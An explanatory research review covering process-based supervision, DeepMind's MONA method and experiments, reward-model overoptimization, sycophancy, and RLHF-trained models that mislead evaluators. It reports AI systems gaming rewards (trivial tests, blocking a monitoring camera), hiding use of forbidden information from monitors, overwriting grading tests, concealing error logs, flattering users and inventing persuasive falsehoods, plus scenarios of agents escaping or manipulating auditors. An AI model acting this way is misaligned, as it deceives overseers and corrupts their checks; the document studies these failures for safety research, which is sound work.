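Byrnes then identified a possible flaw. In his example, an agent with unmonitored internet access is asked to design a cheaper lidar unit, a laser sensor used in cars. While "thinking", it breaks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, and uses it to propose an excellent first step. By rewarding the proposal, the auditors also reward the break-in. Karnofsky replied that auditors could require the agent to generate its alternatives without a browser or other tools, while leaving its ordinary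 work unrestricted. Byrnes concluded that isolation is essential during the thinking that training rewards. During that time, the agent can use a saved copy of the internet, but it can't send data out or talk to people.

### One less reason to seek power

Money, influence and computing power help with almost any goal. An agent may stumble on a slightly improper way to get them, which helps it do better at its task and earn a higher reward. If nobody notices, training makes this behavior more common, and later attempts can become bolder and better hidden. Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's scheme breaks this loop, because the agent never earns reward from the real-world results of its actions.

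An agent trained this way still earns reward for impressing auditors. Byrnes expects its explanations to grow more elaborate and, where auditors can't check them, to become manipulative and even include disinformation. Karnofsky replies that making proposals look better than they are isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI takeover. Byrnes is inclined to agree, and adds that manipulating auditors for a high score seems much less bad than manipulating them into helping the agent escape.

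They disagree more about what the agent comes to want. To predict an auditor's rating, the agent has to predict what the auditor expects to happen, so thoughts about the future will tend to go with high ratings. Byrnes thinks the agent will probably develop some preferences about the future as a result. This is a form of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. Training would correct the agent if those preferences lowered its next rating, but usually they would raise it. The preferences might conflict with high ratings only in a new situation, such as a real chance to escape, when a correction would come too late.

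Byrnes illustrated the danger by replacing the AI with Rose, a very smart person locked in a box, who might spend her thinking time planning an escape. Karnofsky objected that this assumes the conclusion, because Rose already has aims of her own. The training is meant to make dangerous aims less likely to form, and he claimed only that they might not appear if nobody reinforces the behavior. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), he argued that accurate rewards offer a real hope of safe systems at roughly human level, and that dividing tasks into parts could help make them accurate.

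Karnofsky and Byrnes disagree partly about how future systems will learn. Karnofsky hoped they would learn mostly by imitating human text, with a little reinforcement learning added. Byrnes expected reinforcement learning to be central, and thought that would make unintended goals much more likely. A later comment on Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) noted that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had made reinforcement learning look more important. That favors Byrnes's forecast, but it doesn't test Karnofsky's claim, which he extended to systems trained purely by reinforcement learning as long as every reward is process-based.

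### The worker who cares only about the next step

Byrnes's stronger objection is that such an agent might not get much done. He asks the reader to imagine being a worker who doesn't care whether a project succeeds, only how each proposed step would look to a boss who occasionally inspects one. While writing an email, the worker sincerely believes that the world will end just before it goes out, and that the boss will then judge the email and send the worker to heaven or hell. When the world doesn't end, the worker starts the next email with the same belief.

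Byrnes's worker considers consequences only insofar as the boss might foresee them. Managing such a worker is much stranger than managing a lazy employee, who still knows that the recipient may reply and that a performance review is coming.

Suppose the worker is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. That could be an excellent question or a waste of time, and the boss can't tell which without knowing a great deal about the design so far. Byrnes argues that, when auditing, the boss would have to pick out the useful proposal from perhaps a million similar ones, because only she wants the project to advance. In the extreme case, she would have to redo much of the work herself.

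Suppose the project takes 100 days and the boss audits 20 random steps. If catching up took as long as doing the work, an average audit would need 50 days of preparation, and 20 separate auditors would spend 1,000 days in total. One auditor who followed the project throughout would need only about 100 days, but that is as long as doing the project alone. Reading finished work is usually much faster than producing it, so real audits should take less time, but auditing only a few steps still doesn't necessarily make auditing quick.

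An agent's requests for information are also hard to judge. The agent might propose spending $225 on a laser-safety standard because it is unsure of the rules, or it might already know them and have learned that such proposals score well. Unless auditors can read what the agent knows, they can reward only the requests that look useful to them, which may not be the ones that resolve the agent's confusion.

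Some good actions also look wrong to experts. Byrnes gives the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The move worked for reasons that people couldn't readily see. Careful auditors with AI assistance would approve more actions like this, but he doubts that they would approve all of them.

Byrnes thinks supervising process could limit a system so much that it couldn't do anything significant, though he allows that for the AI of 2023 it might have had no effect on capability or even improved it. He also warns that his argument assumes systems that learn somewhat as human brains do, and may not apply to language models. That caveat matters a lot for the bolt example, because a model that has learned from engineers' writing will tend to ask sensible questions before anyone audits it, so developers don't have to rely on audits to find every good step. They can count on those habits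 less as the model goes through more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's results with step labels don't settle the matter, because a grader can see a whole mathematical solution, but the boss sees only one email from a long project. Researchers have since tested the trade-off more directly in small experiments with a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

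## Rewarding approved actions instead of observed results

Karnofsky and Byrnes were arguing about a proposal that, as far as Byrnes knew, nobody had written up formally or tested. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind did both in *MONA* (2025). Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, later confirmed that it was the same idea Byrnes had described, and traced it to Christiano and Uesato.

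In the name, "myopic optimization" means that training adjusts each action using only the reward for that action, not later rewards. "Non-myopic approval" means that this reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The policy can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only when the overseer expects those benefits.

### Exploits that take more than one action

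A single-step reward hack is one undesired action that earns a high reward, such as a sycophantic reply. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. For example, a builder might talk a client out of the final inspection and then skimp on the wiring. Canceling the inspection earns the builder nothing if the wiring is good, and bad wiring earns nothing if an inspector finds it.

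Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch than single-step ones. With ten options at each step, an overseer has ten single actions to judge but 100,000 five-step plans. Early actions can also weaken the checks on later ones, or lead to situations no person has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues try to stop training from rewarding an early action for what a later one gains, rather than make the overseer better at spotting such plans.

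### What each method maximizes

Let s be the current situation, a an action and s′ the situation that follows. The two methods choose actions like this:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: maximize r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

MONA: maximize r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r and r_I are the immediate reward, v(s′) is the total reward the policy can expect from the next situation onward, and E averages over what might happen. Training estimates v from the rewards that actually follow, so a large reward at step 40 makes the actions that led to it more likely, including ones at step 1. MONA replaces the v(s′) term with r_A, the overseer's approval. To train this way, the researchers split each attempt into one-step episodes and update each action on its own reward.

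Suppose an agent writes ten tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded for the share of its tests that pass. It could write ten varied tests or ten copies of one trivial test.

| Tests | Immediate reward | Expected later reward | Overseer's estimate | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Ten copies of a trivial test | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

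Ordinary training favors the trivial test because the program will pass it every time, while MONA favors the varied tests the overseer thinks will be more useful.

Suppose instead that the overseer misses the trick and gives both options 0.7. Both MONA totals are then 0.9, so training pushes the agent neither toward the trivial test nor away from it, and what the agent writes depends on its habits from earlier training. If the overseer prefers the trivial test, perhaps because it looks tidier, and gives it 0.8, MONA will teach the agent to write it. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks like this one.

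MONA can perform well despite its one-step horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would get, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval equals the future reward a human expert would get, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterward, whereas an imitator does what the expert would have done.

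But both proofs measure performance by the same reward that may be faulty. An overseer who perfectly forecast the later rewards in the table would give the trivial test 1.0 and the varied tests 0.6, and a MONA agent would then choose the trivial test too. The approval has to reflect what the overseer wants rather than forecast the score.

### What the incentive theorem covers

The paper's main theorem uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the action. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent can gain by influencing any of them. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the immediate situation, but nothing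 later.

In the builder's case, canceling the inspection would no longer earn anything from the cheap wiring that follows. It could still earn approval if the builder convinced the client that inspections are a waste of money. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rule this out, since the agent can gain by misleading the approver about the current action. They suggest letting the agent explain why its action is a good idea, which would help an overseer recognize clever proposals, but warn that this also makes single-step hacking more likely.

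The theorem also concerns what training rewards, but a trained model may do things that training never rewarded. In a blog post about the paper, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe two ways this could go wrong. A series of actions that each look best to the overseer might happen to add up to a hack. Or a model that has picked up its own goals might choose an action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA gives the model no reason to do this, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the goals.

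### Tests, loans and a camera

The experiments compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could affect earlier actions. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on two-step tasks.

The agent, a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for long code. The researchers also ran separate, high-quality tests that were not used in training.

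After about 500 training steps, the agent trained the ordinary way was repeating a single trivial test. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten of its tests used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent later settled on programs that always returned the same constant. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less of the reward used in training but did better on the separate tests.

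The scorer didn't reward coverage, so this is close to the case where the overseer doesn't notice the trick. If anything, it gave MONA a slight reason to prefer trivial tests too, because they are easier to get right. MONA still learned to write useful ones, presumably because the model was already inclined to write varied tests. A model without that inclination might have done worse. The researchers had also told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, because without that instruction it was already too good at these problems to improve. They think the instruction affected what the model tried during training.

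The agent summarized a made-up loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was not supposed to consider nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

Ordinary training produced an agent that scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor hardly ever flagged a problem. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about as high as an agent can using finances alone, and changing the nationality didn't affect its score.

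In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still used the information without mentioning it, which showed that the monitor wasn't causing the omission. The researchers suspect the model already avoided the subject before this training. This complicates the lesson from Google's accidental penalty on reasoning, because here a model learned to hide what it was using without any pressure to do so.

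To check whether the loan hack really took two steps, the researchers gave the agent's summaries to a separate, unchanging copy of the model and let that copy decide. Early in training, the copy did almost as well as the agent, so the hack depended almost entirely on how the agent wrote the summary. Later, the agent did clearly better than the copy, which suggests that its two steps had become coordinated.

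The third setting is a game on a four-by-four grid, where an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. If it blocks the camera with one box, it can push the other into the hole without ending the game, and then push in the first. Suppose it takes 6 moves to push in one box and 15 to block the camera and push in both. The intended plan then earns 0.94 and the hack earns 1.85.

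The researchers computed the approval from a policy that already played the game as intended, so the experiment tested MONA with a nearly ideal overseer. With a horizon of one step, the agent learned to push in one box and stop. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent increasingly learned to block the camera.

The researchers also added random noise to the approval to imitate a worse overseer. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon just to complete the task, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, so that the hack took more moves, they could lengthen the horizon further before the agent started hacking.

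MONA might have worked only because the agent never came across the hack. To test this, the researchers ran a follow-up experiment that started training from a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. The graph shows the best of three runs, but the researchers report that all three were similar.

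The researchers built all three settings to make hacking possible and easy to see. They also report a failed fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but ended up competing as usual, so there was no multi-step hack for MONA to prevent.

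### How observed outcomes bring the hacks back

Checking what happens next seems like a natural way to improve an overseer's estimates. In the loan setting, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent being trained no longer made the loan decision, so it couldn't coordinate with its future self.

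The hack still reappeared, because the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality without any mention of it. In terms of the theorem, the approval now depended on what happened after the action, which created a new path from the action, through the next decision, to a reward that counted.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to set the approval. The list below runs roughly from safest to least safe.

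| How the overseer sets the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Judges whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | The agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Judges how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will pay off and not mention that it is a hack |
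| Finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Training has the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that judging the action's usefulness without seeing what follows will often be best, and they describe the rewards in their main experiments this way. Recognizing a good plan is usually easier than coming up with one, so the agent can still do things the overseer wouldn't have thought of. They leave testing the whole range in a realistic setting to future work.

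Many process reward models fall near the unsafe end of this range because their automatic labels measure how often sampled continuations reach the right answer. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies the idea to agents by training a model to predict the chance of eventual success after each action. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* trains its model to predict the average reward that followed the action in earlier attempts.

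A scorer of this kind is trained on outcomes, though it may look like an overseer judging in advance because it scores each step before the next action happens. If blocking the camera usually led to a high reward in its training data, it will give a high score to pushing a box toward the camera. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such outcome-based labels for MONA. The danger is probably smaller in mathematics, where no line of a solution can change the answer key, and larger for an agent that can edit the tests used to grade it.

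Safe scores for each step aren't enough if training adds them up over time, because an early action can still earn reward by raising later scores. In a comment on the blog post, Shah said developers can choose what people or programs give feedback on and, separately, whether later rewards count toward earlier actions. The main experiments tested only the second choice. The ordinary agents also received a reward at every step, but they still learned to hack it.

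Most recent work on training agents has moved toward rewarding observed results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers, published between January 2024 and July 2026, on how to divide credit among a model's actions. Of these, 56 introduce new ways to divide a signal derived from the outcome. Such methods are needed because an agent may take 64 turns to fix one software problem and get a single reward at the end.

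Some of these methods use language models as judges but still rely on what happens in the environment. For example, *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge pick out a part of an attempt that may have been decisive. The agent then continues from there in the real environment, and the results determine the credit. This should show more accurately which actions lead to reward. If the reward is faulty, it should also identify and reinforce the actions that set up a hack.

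### Replacing the perfect overseer

Real overseers don't have a program that already encodes the right way to do the task, as the camera experiment did. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing that program with a learned approver made of two simple classifiers. Given the situation and the action, one estimated the probability that the agent would behave as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

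| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from data files that the original team released, so they confirm what the published data contain but do not independently replicate the neural-network runs. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the game, in which a program computes the best policy directly instead of training a network.

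The last row is new, but it provides little evidence about learned approval. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. With more training, it might have learned to do the task or to block the camera. The 11.9% is therefore better evidence of too little training than of a performance loss inherent in imperfect approval.

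The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from. Researchers can easily supply these in a game where they know what the hack looks like, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize it. An approver for those cases would have to learn from people's judgments of which actions seem useful.

### What MONA gives up

In the programming setting, an agent could also hack the reward within a single step, by skipping the trivial tests and writing a program that lists each test's input and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in some cases, but it didn't become the best strategy because such programs are long and the reward penalized length. They argue that hacks within one step are usually easier to detect and less dangerous, because a single action can do only a limited amount. They call this argument pragmatic, and it depends on keeping the steps small.

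**Step size.** A step should be small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. One turn of a conversation might suit a weak system. Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a far more capable one.

Developers can also train an agent to look a few steps ahead. Each action then earns the rewards of the next M steps plus the overseer's approval of where the agent ends up, and nothing after that counts. A longer horizon generally brings more capability and more room for hacking, but not always. In a small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a better path than one that looks two steps ahead, and their total rewards are 91 and −91. An agent could also happen to take the first half of a hack that is longer than its horizon, so the researchers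 can't prove that a given horizon excludes all longer hacks. They consider this much less dangerous than training an agent to search for them.

An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned AlphaGo's move 37, because the experts watching thought it was a mistake. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is unreliable, a high-scoring action that nobody understands may be brilliant or may be a hack. Overseers often can't tell which, so avoiding the hacks with MONA also means losing the brilliant actions.

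This drawback is related to Byrnes's worry that such an agent might not get much done. A commenter on the blog post similarly objected that computer-using agents might learn to impress their judges without completing any tasks. Shah replied that a weak agent probably wouldn't fool its judges systematically. If it clicked "Menu" when it should have clicked "Book", and a careless overseer approved, the overseer would see the mistake in the history and approve of going back. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which he considered mostly safe. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

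Another commenter wondered whether it would be simpler to let the overseer choose the actions. In both language-model settings, MONA agents improved during training on the measure the researchers really cared about. In the loan setting, the agent and the monitor started as the same model, so the agent learned something beyond what that model could already do. But part of the reward came from checking whether the final decision was right, so the improvement didn't come from the monitor's approval alone.

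Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. Those systems were weak enough that developers could usually notice a hack and change the reward, so MONA would have made them score worse for little benefit. They recommended better monitoring instead, but thought MONA might become necessary once developers could no longer count on detecting hacks. It might be worth using earlier if even rare, disguised failures of a safety property would be unacceptable.

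They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. In their example, an agent trained against a malware scanner learns to disguise its malicious code. Under MONA, disguising the code would earn no extra reward unless the overseer thought it was useful.

Part of that advice is out of date. Shah wrote at the time that there wasn't much serious reward hacking, but since then models have overwritten the tests that grade them, and an agent has invented a second identity to get its code past a reviewer. These incidents strengthen the case for trying MONA on current agents, but they don't show that the benefit would be worth the lost performance.

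### Later tests on language-model agents

The DeepMind team had wanted to try more realistic tasks, but Shah explained that when the project began, it was hard to get multi-step reinforcement learning working on language models at all. He expected it to be easier by 2025, but the main researchers had moved on to other work. Heath continued to use the camera game.

The closest later evidence comes from Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). They converted classic grid games for studying AI safety into text and trained open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. Each game gives the agent a visible reward and keeps a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In one game, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is watching, but the hidden score always includes the penalty. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible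 reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In another game, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a circular track. The models learned to go back and forth over one arrow, which earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried giving credit to individual steps by comparing different actions taken from the same position. This made no difference in the shortcut game. The models took the shortcut so quickly and consistently that they never found the safe route, so there was nothing to compare the shortcut with. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it.

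The credit for each step still came from the visible reward, so this wasn't a test of MONA. It does show that finer feedback won't prevent hacking when it relies on the same faulty measure. It also suggests two difficulties for MONA. First, the boat earns points as soon as it crosses the arrow, so a short horizon alone wouldn't remove the hack, and the overseer's disapproval of turning back would have to outweigh the points. Second, MONA can reinforce only actions that the agent tries. In the camera game, a neural network that had always hacked tried enough alternatives to learn the intended behavior, but the language models in the shortcut game may need to see examples of the safe route before they take it and an overseer can approve it.

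## How rewards learned from human judgments fail

MONA depends on an overseer who judges actions well. RLHF depends on human judgment even more, because its reward comes from a model of people's choices. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat the many ways this goes wrong as one gap between what people want and what the reward measures. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, divide the gap in two. Suppose a developer wants a correct program, a person with ten minutes to spare rates it, and the preference reward model predicts that rating. The reward can be wrong because the model predicts the rating incorrectly or because the person overlooked a bug.

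Both problems can occur even when people's preferences are stable, because a reward can fail to measure those preferences. A system that changes what its users want creates more problems.

### When more training makes replies worse

When a policy trains against a preference reward model, its score keeps rising, but the real quality of its replies often improves only for a while. Tracking real quality would take a huge number of human ratings, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

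They measured how far the policy had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R followed one curve when they picked the best of n replies and another when they used reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

A larger α gives more improvement at a given distance, and a larger β makes the improvement turn into a loss sooner. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β · log d, is zero. This happens at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R equals β · d. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.72.

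| Distance d | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

At d = 7.39 the policy is no better than the starting model, and beyond that it is worse, even though the score it trains on keeps rising.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain this decline, because they make gains smaller but don't turn them into losses. If such errors vary as much as true quality does, a reply that scores 2 points above average is still about 1 point better than average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies that are unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

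A larger reward model reduced β and left α almost unchanged. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.72 to 4.48 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79. The KL penalty, the standard safeguard in RLHF, had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

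The best-known remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. If α and β were the same in every round, splitting the distance into k rounds would add β · d · log k to the gold score. Four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 7.39 from zero to about 5.1. This estimate is surely too optimistic, because it assumes each new reward model is as reliable on the policy's new replies as the first one was on the old ones.

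Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of preference data:

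largest gain ∝ √( min( log M, K ) )

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Optimizing the policy is like choosing the best item from a large pool. K limits how selective the policy can be, and M limits how well anyone can tell which items are good. To make use of one more unit of K, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

The experiments tested how the gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. That formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. The experiments selected or reweighted existing replies and didn't train a policy.

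Another remedy is to combine several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), this works better when the models differ in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning, but it doesn't eliminate reward hacking because all the models share some mistakes. Reward hacking is also hard to detect from a reward model's scores. In a best-of-n test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the standard reward model scored its chosen replies higher than two alternatives scored theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's choices lowest.

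All these experiments use a model as the gold standard, so they leave out the gap between what people choose and what they want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Sycophancy

A preference reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, including agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic collected to train assistants. GPT-4 described each pair of replies by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the human choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though people also tended to prefer more truthful replies.

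No feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But even a rise from 50% to 56% adds 0.24 points of reward under the Bradley-Terry formula, and a policy can gain this extra reward whenever a user reveals an opinion.

AI assistants in 2023 were easy to sway. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by responding to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. They also found that when a user stated a misconception, Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

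However, optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. In one test, the assistant analyzed poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. Reinforcement learning made it repeat the user's error more often, while picking the best of up to 32 replies made it do so less often. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of release because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI explained that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's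 behavior was slightly off. The trial may have looked good because its users also favored agreeable replies. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites studies in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic replies even when those replies affected their decisions.

More recent measurements suggest that preference training is only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

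| Behavior | After pretraining | After imitating example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase came during a final stage of training on verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3 went from siding with users 81.8% of the time to 93.5%. There is no obvious reason why those rewards would favor agreement.

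Human approval may still be partly responsible. Developers often train chatbots to imitate replies from earlier chatbots, which can pass on habits the earlier ones learned from ratings. The behaviors in the table also aren't equally bad. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief, which excludes siding with someone on a matter of opinion.

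Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, disagree with Yang and colleagues about which stage of training first leads models to drop an answer when a user objects. Across 13 versions of models from five families, they found that models rarely did this after pretraining alone, but that every version with further training did. Pretrained models aren't built for conversation, so the two teams may have gotten different results because they prompted the models differently. Both teams found the behavior before preference training. All these figures are weak evidence about today's commercial assistants, which are far larger and whose developers have had a strong reason to work on the problem since 2025.

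Better rewards help. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best. About 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal scorer that always favored the truth made the choice. Much of the problem therefore came from the reward, but even a perfect reward can only select from the replies the model writes.

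### Evaluators who miss the mistakes

A policy can earn approval through sycophancy, which appeals to what a person already believes, or by making its errors harder to find. Wen and colleagues tested the second possibility with models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could compare approval with correctness before and after training.

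| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

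The trained models had learned to invent convincing statistics, quote selectively and keep their arguments consistent. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own quick tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

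As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The programming experiment is a slightly unusual example of RLHF because its reward didn't come from a preference reward model. The team had noticed that people write roughly two simple tests per program, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward matched human ratings almost as well as one person's ratings matched another's.

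Careful readers with more than three minutes could find the mistakes, since the correct answers came from groups of people with no time limit. But more time for raters isn't enough if the reward model learns only a rough version of their judgment. The ratings behind the first reward in the table also came from people without a time limit, and training on them still produced a misleading model. Critiques written by another model, or debates between models, might help evaluators more, though Wen and colleagues point out that few researchers have tried such methods on errors this well disguised.

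### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a patient expert can't judge actions they can't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log is blank, the evaluator can't tell whether an installation failed with its errors hidden or the agent never tried.

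Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a blank log hides a failure. The values below are invented.

| What happened | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | 5 | 5 |
| It failed, with the error visible | −2 | −2 |
| It failed, with the error hidden | −3 | −0.3 |
| The agent didn't try | 0 | −0.3 |

If installations work half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible is worth 1.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. An agent that hides errors is worth only 1.0, but the evaluator values it at 2.35, so training favors hiding them. To remove this incentive, the evaluator would have to suspect that at least two out of three blank logs hide a failure.

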